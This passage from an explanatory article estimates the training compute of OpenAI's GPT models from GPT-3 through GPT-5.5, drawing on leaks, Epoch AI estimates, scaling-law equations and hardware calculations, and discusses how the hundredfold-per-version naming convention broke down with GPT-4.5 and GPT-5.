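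The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was probably somewhat more than a hundredfold, which partly offsets the smaller jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two exact hundredfold steps would multiply training compute by 10,000. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 11,000 times GPT-2's, and Anthropic's two ratios multiply to 12,500.

### Mostly more data

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, OpenAI put nearly all of the extra compute into a bigger model, but from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the leak is right, it put nearly all of it into processing more text.

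| | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 165 times | about 70 times |
| Active parameters | 117 times | 1.6 times |
| Total parameters | 117 times | about 10 times |
| Tokens processed | about 1.4 times | about 43 times |

The first column uses Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-2, and the second uses the leaked parameter and token counts. Because only active parameters count toward compute, GPT-4 could be ten times larger than GPT-3 while using only 1.6 times as much compute per token.

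If OpenAI had again put the whole increase into model size, training a dense model on 300 billion tokens, the model would have had about 12 trillion parameters. It would have been very hard to offer to the public, because a dense model has to load all its parameters from memory to produce each token. Patel and Wong calculate that even a dense model with 1 trillion parameters could not generate text at a comfortable speed on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. They think OpenAI turned to a mixture of experts more because of the cost of running the model than the cost of training it.

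GPT-3 was also trained on too little text for its size, and the loss equation from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what OpenAI gained by correcting this. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.83 for a dense model with 280 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens. The loss above the equation's floor of 1.69 falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.14, and about 95% of that drop comes from the additional tokens. GPT-4's actual loss is unknown, and the estimate leaves out the parameters in experts that aren't used for a given token, which presumably also help.

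It is less clear whether OpenAI used enough data. GPT-4 processed about 46 tokens for each active parameter, more than twice Chinchilla's 20, but only about 7 for each of its total parameters. Chinchilla was a dense model, so all its parameters were active and its ratio can't be used to choose between the two counts. The thread's author thinks OpenAI should have used twice as many tokens and takes the shortfall as a sign that the company was struggling to find good text.

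The 13 trillion tokens include repeats. According to the thread, OpenAI trained on the text twice and the code four times, so there were at most 6.5 trillion distinct tokens, or 27 times the roughly 240 billion in GPT-3's training.

### GPT-3.5 and the gains in test scores

GPT-3.5 came between the two, and OpenAI has not published its size or training data either. Epoch AI has estimated its training compute at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 8 times GPT-3's total and an eighth of GPT-4's. Both increases are close to the convention's tenfold half-step, but they are weak support for it because so little is known about GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

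OpenAI compared GPT-4 mainly with GPT-3.5, so the published gains reflect a compute ratio nearer to 8 than to 67. The best-known result is from a simulated US bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, around the 10th percentile of human test-takers, and GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th. Scores rose from 70.0% to 86.4% on MMLU and from 48.1% to 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. About a quarter of the HumanEval problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data, but OpenAI found that the model still scored 65.6% on the rest.

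Other scores hardly changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English Language, an exam for American high-school students, and 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination. Of 45 hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4 solved 3.

GPT-4's gains on exams appear to come mainly from pretraining, not from better post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model did as well on average as the version OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback. Better data and methods could have contributed to the gains, along with more compute.

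### Predicting GPT-4's loss in advance

Developers normally improve a training method by trial and error, but this was impractical at GPT-4's size because each attempt would have occupied 20,000 or more chips for about three months. OpenAI had also had trouble moving beyond GPT-3. In remarks from June 2023 that Thompson quotes, its leadership described "a whole year of failed attempts to exceed it", after which the company rebuilt its training software. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, later calculated that a single Microsoft data centre could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month.

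OpenAI therefore wanted the new software to behave predictably at every scale, so that engineers could test things on small models and rely on the results for a large one. To check this, it trained a series of small models with the same method as GPT-4 and measured each one's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted a curve to the results:

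L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, c is the floor that the loss approaches, and b is negative. Using values for a, b and c from the small models, OpenAI could calculate the expected loss at GPT-4's compute. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

The largest of the small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about as much as GPT-2. At GPT-4's utilisation, about 240 A100s could have done that much computation in a day. The series also included far smaller runs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that the full range of compute, including GPT-4, covers about ten orders of magnitude.

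The curve extrapolated across a factor of 10,000 in compute, or two generations at a hundredfold each. A company with software this predictable could therefore use fairly cheap experiments to estimate the loss of a model two generations ahead, then decide whether the improvement was worth the money. OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecast shortly after the run had started, too late to inform that decision. The forecast instead served as a test of the method and a check on the run, because a final loss well above the curve would have suggested that something had gone wrong.

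Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to predict the share of HumanEval problems that GPT-4 would solve. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

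Results from smaller models do not reliably predict a larger model's performance on every task. One exception is Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time instead of by how it turned out. Scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the wrong answers. As a model improves, it may assign a higher probability to the correct choice but still get the question wrong if the probability of another choice rises even more. To predict the score, a developer would need to forecast the probabilities of the wrong choices as well as the right one.

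## GPT-4.5 and the tenfold step

Every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. The first larger model was GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post that Thompson reproduces that the company had called it Orion internally and that it would be "our last non-chain-of-thought model". Chain-of-thought models, also called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4.5 answers directly, so its improvements had to come mainly from a larger pretraining run.

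OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model but did not disclose its size or training compute. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors* (Kahn, 2025) mentions outside estimates of 4 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Nobody outside the company knows how many of these parameters are active or how many tokens the model was trained on, so the compute has to be estimated from the hardware.

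### Estimating compute from the hardware

A common outside estimate assumes 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 = 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about 15 times Epoch AI's central estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run instead of its FLOP, because it had better evidence about the cluster and the dates. Its range is 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, with the run probably starting in May 2024 and ending in September. The number of chips comes from a third-party estimate and from Epoch AI's own study of satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40% utilisation, these ranges convert to FLOP as follows:

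| Chips and duration | GPT-4.5 compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | GPT-4.5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 chips, 90 days | 1.2 | 6 |
| 63,000 chips, 122 days (middle of both ranges) | 2.6 | 13 |
| 100,000 chips, 90 days | 3.1 | 15 |
| 100,000 chips, 165 days | 5.6 | 27 |

The first and last rows are unlikely, since each combines two extreme values.

Epoch AI's cost figures fit a similar range. Its article on GPT-5 uses about $200 million as a round figure for GPT-4.5's pretraining, but a footnote suggests the cost was slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million would buy 3.6 × 10²⁶, or 7 and 17 times GPT-4's total.

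The estimate could be higher if GPT-4.5 was trained at low precision. *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement* points out that OpenAI's launch video mentions low-precision training. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so if the whole run used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, every total in the table would double. The true effect was probably smaller, because developers usually keep some calculations in formats with more bits.

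GPT-4's compute is uncertain too. Dividing the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 gives ratios of 6 and 32. A ratio of 10 to 15 is most likely, but a much larger one is possible.

### Ten times more compute, or ten times more efficient?

The system card that OpenAI (2025) published with the model describes GPT-4.5 as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Efficiency is the performance a developer gets from each FLOP. Taken literally, the phrase means that OpenAI could now match GPT-4 with less than a tenth of the compute. The figure does not measure how much compute GPT-4.5 used.

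Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms, measured against a fixed older method. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and used it ten times as efficiently, its effective compute was a hundred times GPT-4's.

A tenfold gain in efficiency is plausible. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* assumes that efficiency improves fourfold each year, or 16-fold over two years. But the system card gives no measurement, and the wording may be a careless way of saying that the model took ten times more compute. OpenAI began the same sentence by saying that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", and Kahn reports that the company deleted that line within hours.

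Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also mixed compute and efficiency when he explained the name to Kantrowitz (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*. He said the company can predict the effect of an order-of-magnitude improvement in compute and efficiency, and that GPT-4.5 matched its expectations for a 4.5 model. If he meant a factor of ten for both together, a 16-fold gain in efficiency would leave GPT-4.5 with less training compute than GPT-4, which the hardware evidence rules out. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), mentions only "every new order of magnitude of compute". OpenAI most likely meant roughly ten times more training compute, or half a version number under the hundredfold convention, with the efficiency gains on top.

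### What the run demanded

In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation between Altman and three people who worked on GPT-4.5. Alex Paino led the machine-learning side of pretraining, Amin Tootoonchian was chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam worked on data efficiency. The accounts below rely partly on automatic transcription, so the exact wording of quotes is less reliable than the general story.

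According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the project began about two years before the release, when the team knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team spent about a year preparing for the final run. It did large trial runs and checked whether each planned improvement still helped as the models grew, because a change that helps a small model can stop helping at a larger scale. The model and hardware groups began designing the system together six to nine months ahead.

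Building GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Repeating an earlier step is much easier. In Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, Paino estimates that a team of five to ten could now build GPT-4. OpenAI had already done something similar with GPT-4o, a model about as good as GPT-4 that reused many methods from the GPT-4.5 project.

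No single cluster had enough chips available, so OpenAI spread the training over several. Training this way is difficult because connections between clusters are slower than those inside one. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the software OpenAI had used for GPT-4 could not have handled the run. Because OpenAI used several clusters, the Arizona site may not have held all the chips, which is another reason the compute estimate could be too low.

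Larger clusters also break down more often. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every four and a half hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one about every 26 minutes. A single failure can stop the whole run. TIMEWELL, a consulting company, quotes Tootoonchian as saying that rare problems become "catastrophic" at large scale. New chips made this worse, since failure rates are highest in the first months of a new hardware generation.

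Some faults were in the software. During the run, the team saw several problems that seemed unrelated, and members voted on the likely cause. The correct explanation had received the fewest votes. It was a bug in PyTorch's summation function, in code that few other users ever run. Fixing it resolved all the problems.

The press had reported that OpenAI had to stop and restart the training of GPT-4.5. Chen told Kantrowitz that this was normal and that the company had done the same with GPT-4 and its reasoning models.

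### From too little compute to too little data

Altman said in the conversation that OpenAI was "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce", referring to training. When GPT-4.5 launched, OpenAI was short of chips to run it. Paying developers could use it at once, but because of the shortage, ChatGPT users without the $200-a-month Pro plan had to wait until the following week or later.

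Data was the new constraint. If model size and data grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a tenfold increase in compute calls for about 3.2 times more tokens, or about 41 trillion if GPT-4 used the 13 trillion in the leak. The leaked figure already counted some text two to four times, so OpenAI would have needed a great deal of new text or many more repeats. The number of tokens it used is unknown.

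The speakers expected progress to come from methods that learn more from the same text, in steps of 10% or 20%. According to Weights & Biases, they estimated that language models need about 100,000 times more data than people to learn the same things. Closing that gap would take about 63 successive gains of 20%.

### Results and price

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

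| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

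Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o comes closer to isolating the effect of compute than comparing it with the original GPT-4, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o shared many methods. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is 5 to 26 times that amount.

In that comparison, the extra compute improved every score, but by very different amounts. GPT-4.5 answered many more factual questions correctly, and it gave false answers to 37.1% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. It gained less than 4 points on the multilingual exam questions, where GPT-4o was already strong. It scored far below o3-mini on mathematics and SWE-bench Verified, although o3-mini was a much cheaper model, whose advantage came from reasoning.

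Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query. Chen had told Kantrowitz 60% for everyday use and almost 70% for professional work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found that GPT-4.5 could complete half of tasks around 30 minutes long. GPT-4.5's overall results on METR's tests were between those of GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model.

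OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. That was 30 times GPT-4o's price for input and 15 times its price for output. OpenAI said at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers, and about six weeks later it announced that it would stop.

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the field, called it "a nothing burger". In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster". Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) said the release showed that larger pretraining runs faced enormous costs, a shortage of good data and diminishing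 returns. The team, however, said in the April conversation that people liked the model much more than expected.

GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because a tenfold increase in compute is a small step. The loss equation from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss of 1.83 for a dense model with GPT-4's active parameters and training tokens. Ten times more compute, divided evenly between parameters and data, lowers this to about 1.79. The same equation gives a fall of 0.17 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, about four times as large. GPT-4.5's real loss is unknown, but a tenfold increase was too small to justify expecting another jump like the one to GPT-4.

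### Was GPT-4.5 on trend?

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by Trevor Chow and a co-author, argues that GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected for its compute. To set that expectation, they needed models that differed in little besides pretraining compute, so they chose eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They assumed that training efficiency had hardly changed between these models because Meta released them all within eight months in 2024.

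They then fitted a relationship between the Llama models' compute and their benchmark scores, and used it to predict the scores of a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the predictions. Jack Whitaker made the same case in TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), saying that critics had mistaken a logarithmic curve for failure. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar amount to the score, so progress looks slow to anyone thinking in terms of money or chips.

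This analysis assumes the tenfold ratio, but a small error in it would not matter much, because a 15-fold increase is only 18% larger than a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is also fairly short. The largest Llama model, trained on roughly 40 tokens per parameter, took about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the essay assumes 2.5 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, about six times as much.

Post-training is a bigger problem. One reader objected that it had become more effective over time and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks in question. GPT-4.5 could therefore have beaten a curve based on Meta's models because OpenAI's post-training was better, even if the extra pretraining had helped less than expected. Settling this would require access to the base models, which OpenAI has not released.

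The essay also describes a second method, which starts from GPT-4's own scores and predicts how much they should have risen. This avoids comparing one company's models with another's, but it also counts the assumed fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, which comes to 16 times over two years. The expected increase in effective compute is therefore 10 × 16 = 160 times, and on a logarithmic scale more than half of that comes from efficiency. The results were very similar to those of the first method, but they are weaker evidence of what compute alone contributed.

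Chen also told Kantrowitz, without giving figures, that OpenAI was seeing "the same returns" from scaling as before and that GPT-4.5 performed as the company had projected from earlier models. Together with the Llama comparison, his account is reasonable evidence that pretraining was still working. But OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model suggests that for most customers the improvement was not worth 15 to 30 times the price.

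### Did OpenAI mean Orion to be GPT-5?

Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company intended Orion to be GPT-5. They said the model never showed the broad jump in ability expected of GPT-5, so OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, although it gives no source.

Chen said the name simply followed the trend. The April conversation partly supports him, because the team said a tenfold step over GPT-4 had been its goal from the start. But both accounts came after OpenAI had chosen the name, and the company had an obvious reason to present the result as planned.

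The hardware made a hundredfold step unrealistic. One hundred times GPT-4's compute is 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have taken 100,000 H100s about 20 months at 40% utilisation, or about 10 months even with 8-bit arithmetic throughout. If OpenAI did plan to call Orion GPT-5, it was hoping for a generation's worth of improvement from much less than the usual increase in compute.

The former employees are probably right that OpenAI considered the name, since two people gave the same account and it fits the long public wait for a GPT-5. Their account is also compatible with OpenAI having planned a tenfold increase in compute, hoped that better methods would make up the rest, and settled on 4.5 when those methods fell short.

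## GPT-5, a new number without a larger training run

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5. As with GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, it did not disclose the training compute. In September, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT version to use less than its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI gives no FLOP figure and bases its argument mainly on where OpenAI could get the most improvement for its money and time.

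### Trading pretraining for post-training

Post-training had used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so developers had plenty of room to increase it once reasoning methods arrived. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less. A developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training would need another $400 million to triple pretraining, but only another $4 million to triple post-training.

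Epoch AI also estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, which uses round numbers, the older approach, as in GPT-4.5, takes about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training achieve the same overall performance, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

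These sums are illustrative, and Epoch AI does not claim that OpenAI spent $22 million on GPT-5. It calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies by benchmark. The saving is probably much smaller for factual knowledge, given that o3-mini scored far below GPT-4.5 on SimpleQA.

At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s. This is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o's training compute, so the cheaper approach amounts to adding reasoning to a model of roughly GPT-4o's scale.

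The savings shrink as post-training grows. When OpenAI launched o3, the reasoning model that preceded GPT-5, it said it had increased the training compute for reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, two such increases make the two equal, and tripling post-training then takes a large amount of compute. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs.

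### Why OpenAI did not simply post-train GPT-4.5

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not combine these post-training methods with the larger scale of GPT-4.5 because the methods were not yet ready for a model of that size. In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt a very large number of problems, and each attempt takes more time and compute with a larger model. So do the experiments needed to find out which methods work. Developers also need suitable problems and data, which take time to design and collect.

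Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A new pretraining run at GPT-4.5's scale or above would have taken months before post-training could start. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as its data, compute and schedule allowed, then released the result.

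This part of the argument is less certain than the part about costs because it depends on OpenAI's internal plans. Before GPT-5 came out, *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reached a different conclusion from similar evidence. The group thought Nvidia's newer chips had put OpenAI on track to post-train a model of GPT-4.5's size, and considered that model the leading candidate for GPT-5. It expected OpenAI to spend about $2 billion on roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, or 50 times GPT-4's compute, with between 20% and 90% of it going to post-training. GPT-4.5's pretraining had probably ended in September 2024, which left OpenAI almost a year for post-training before GPT-5's release.

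The cost of running the model may have mattered more than time. GPT-4.5 had already strained OpenAI's supply of chips, and GPT-5 would be available to everyone, including free users. Epoch AI mentions this motive but is unsure how much weight to give it, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller model on its output. A distilled model keeps much of the larger model's ability and costs much less to run.

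### Other evidence about GPT-5's size

Price gives some indication of a model's size, since larger models cost more to run. OpenAI charged developers $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, the same as for GPT-4o and a fifteenth of the price of GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was also much faster than GPT-4.5. However, Nvidia's newer servers link 72 chips that together can hold a model of several trillion parameters, which makes very large models faster and cheaper to run than on older machines. A low price is also weak evidence of how many tokens OpenAI used to train the model.

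Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's vice president of research, called GPT-5 "o3.1-ish", according to the description of The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025). AI Futures Project believes that OpenAI built the released version of o3 on GPT-4.1, a cheaper model than GPT-4o. If both are right, GPT-5 was a small advance on a model with a fairly small base. But Tworek was discussing how OpenAI's reasoning models had developed and may not have had training compute in mind.

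Later reports are consistent with Epoch AI's argument. In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. Their article is about the strengths of Google's chips and uses OpenAI as a contrast. The following April, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implied that GPT-5 used an older base model or an updated version of one. Neither article gives a source for its claim.

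The two articles differ on whether GPT-4.5 counts as the last full run, perhaps because OpenAI withdrew it so quickly. Both imply that GPT-5 did not come from a new pretraining run on GPT-4.5's scale. Together with the price and Tworek's remark, the articles make Epoch AI's conclusion likely, though none of this evidence measures GPT-5's compute.

### How the counting rules affect the comparison

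GPT-5's total training compute could be large even with a small base model if OpenAI did enough reinforcement learning. If GPT-5 started from a model like GPT-4o, which took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its post-training would have needed at least 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the middle estimate of 2.6 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. That is between 4 and 25 times the compute used to pretrain the base model.

Epoch AI estimates that post-training for OpenAI's reasoning models up to early 2025 took between 1% and 30% as much compute as pretraining the base model. At a growth rate of tenfold every four months, post-training compute could have grown a hundredfold in the about eight months between the preview of o3 in December 2024 and the release of GPT-5. Starting from 1%, it would have equalled pretraining compute, leaving GPT-5's total still well below GPT-4.5's. If it had started from 30%, it would have reached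 30 times pretraining compute, and GPT-5's total would have exceeded GPT-4.5's.

The second case is hard to believe because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. At 10% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about eight months to perform 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI would have had to start training almost as soon as it previewed o3, on a cluster as large as the highest estimate for GPT-4.5's.

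Distillation and synthetic data could change the ranking more easily. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write training data for GPT-5, including GPT-4.5's training compute in GPT-5's total would put GPT-5 ahead. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, but AI Futures Project thinks it generally uses its best models to produce training data for the next ones.

The usual rules for counting training compute treat similar cases very differently. Epoch AI's database includes the compute of any pretrained model that a developer uses as a component, so GPT-5's total would include all of GPT-4.5's pretraining if OpenAI had started from GPT-4.5's parameters. If OpenAI had instead trained a smaller model on GPT-4.5's answers, that compute would normally be left out. Including it would count a large model's training several times if that model supplied data to many smaller ones.

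The ranking probably also changes if experiments are counted. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because the company's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. These figures are uncertain because they are based on reported projections, and they cover everything OpenAI was working on. But the increase is consistent with the many experiments needed to work out how to scale reinforcement learning.

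### What a hundredfold GPT-5 would have needed

The hundredfold target of 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP is about 8 times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Given Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4, the target could be from 0.8 × 10²⁷ to 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

In Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would need roughly 800,000 H100s for about three months, as long as GPT-4's run took. GPT-4 used about 25,000 A100s, according to the leak, and an H100 is about three times as good, so the calculation is 25,000 × 100 / 3. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in total at the start of 2025.

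OpenAI also needed those GPUs for other things. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models for users. The table shows how long 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, on the generous assumption that every GPU was as fast as an H100.

| GPUs devoted to the run | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 800,000 (You's figure) | 2.5 months |
| 500,000 (everything OpenAI had) | 4 months |
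| 280,000 (everything not serving users) | 7 months |

Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would roughly halve these times. Even then, the run in the last row would leave OpenAI without chips for experiments for three and a half months. The GPUs were also spread over several sites, which makes a single run harder.

Transformer uses 10²⁷ FLOP as a round figure for a GPT-5 that kept to the trend, although this is only about 50 times GPT-4's compute. Even this smaller target was impractical. You says the training run would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. Devoting about half of OpenAI's chips to it for three months would, in his words, "be pretty irresponsible".

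Money would have been a smaller obstacle than chips, but still a large one. At $2 per chip-hour, 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP on H100s would cost about $3 billion, a third of OpenAI's projected research and development compute budget for 2025. All of its final training runs in 2024 together took less than a tenth of that year's budget.

### From a training run to a product

The name "GPT-5" appears to have changed meaning during the winter of 2024–25. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* cites a December Wall Street Journal report that a project "known as GPT-5 and code-named Orion" was behind schedule and over budget. The Journal's report supports the former employees who said that OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5, and unlike their account, it was published before OpenAI announced the name GPT-4.5.

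On 12 February 2025 Altman published a roadmap that distinguished Orion from GPT-5. Orion would be GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 would be "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI wanted to combine its GPT models with its o-series reasoning models in one system that could use all the company's tools and decide how long to think. Altman presented this as a way to simplify the products, and said OpenAI hated the model picker, the menu where users choose a model, as much as its users did (Fortune, 2025). The roadmap did not mention training compute.

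In April, OpenAI decided to release o3 separately after all, but it kept the general plan. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls GPT-5 "a unified system" that can respond quickly or think for longer. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes the release as a family of systems, including smaller ones called Mini and Nano. The name therefore covered several models that took different amounts of compute to train, so a single compute figure for "GPT-5" can only refer to the main model.

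The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that as late as June 2025 OpenAI did not consider any model in development good enough to be called GPT-5. The number now stood for a level of ability and a kind of product, and OpenAI could deliver both without a hundredfold increase in training compute.

One explanation is that OpenAI dropped the convention because larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Shines in Coding Tasks*, recalls that The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI was seeing diminishing returns from pretraining. The Decoder adds that some changes to pretraining had worked on small models but failed on larger ones, and that good web data was running short. On this account, OpenAI had no reason to reserve the name GPT-5 for a larger model that might never be worth building.

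Others think the hundredfold model was only delayed. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that data centres large enough for 100 times GPT-4's compute take time to build. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up", meaning that developers would return to it once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Transformer quotes both. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) later gave this view some support, saying that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model code-named "Doug".

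The chip figures favour a delay, since OpenAI could not have trained a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in time for August 2025 even if it had expected excellent returns. But a delay would not restore the convention, because OpenAI has already given the number 5 to a smaller run and the hundredfold model would have to take a later number. Under the original rule, GPT-6 should have 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take 800,000 H100s about 21 years.

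## GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI returned to training a new base model with GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026. Three weeks earlier, Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, had described the model as "a new base, as a new pre-train" and said it drew on about two years of research (quoted in Thompson's *GPT-6*, 2026, a page that collects news about OpenAI's models). OpenAI raised the version number by only half for this new base model, although it had apparently given GPT-5 a whole number without a large new pretraining run.

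OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 was trained in Abilene, Texas, at the first site of the company's Stargate data-centre programme. The site runs Nvidia's GB200 systems, whose Blackwell GPUs are one generation newer than the H100. The post does not give the number of GPUs OpenAI used, but the site's history sets a rough limit. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks the construction through satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements, estimates that the first of eight buildings holds about 50,000 GPUs and that each of the others has the same computing power. The first building was fully running by late September 2025 and the second by late December. The next two probably followed in late May 2026.

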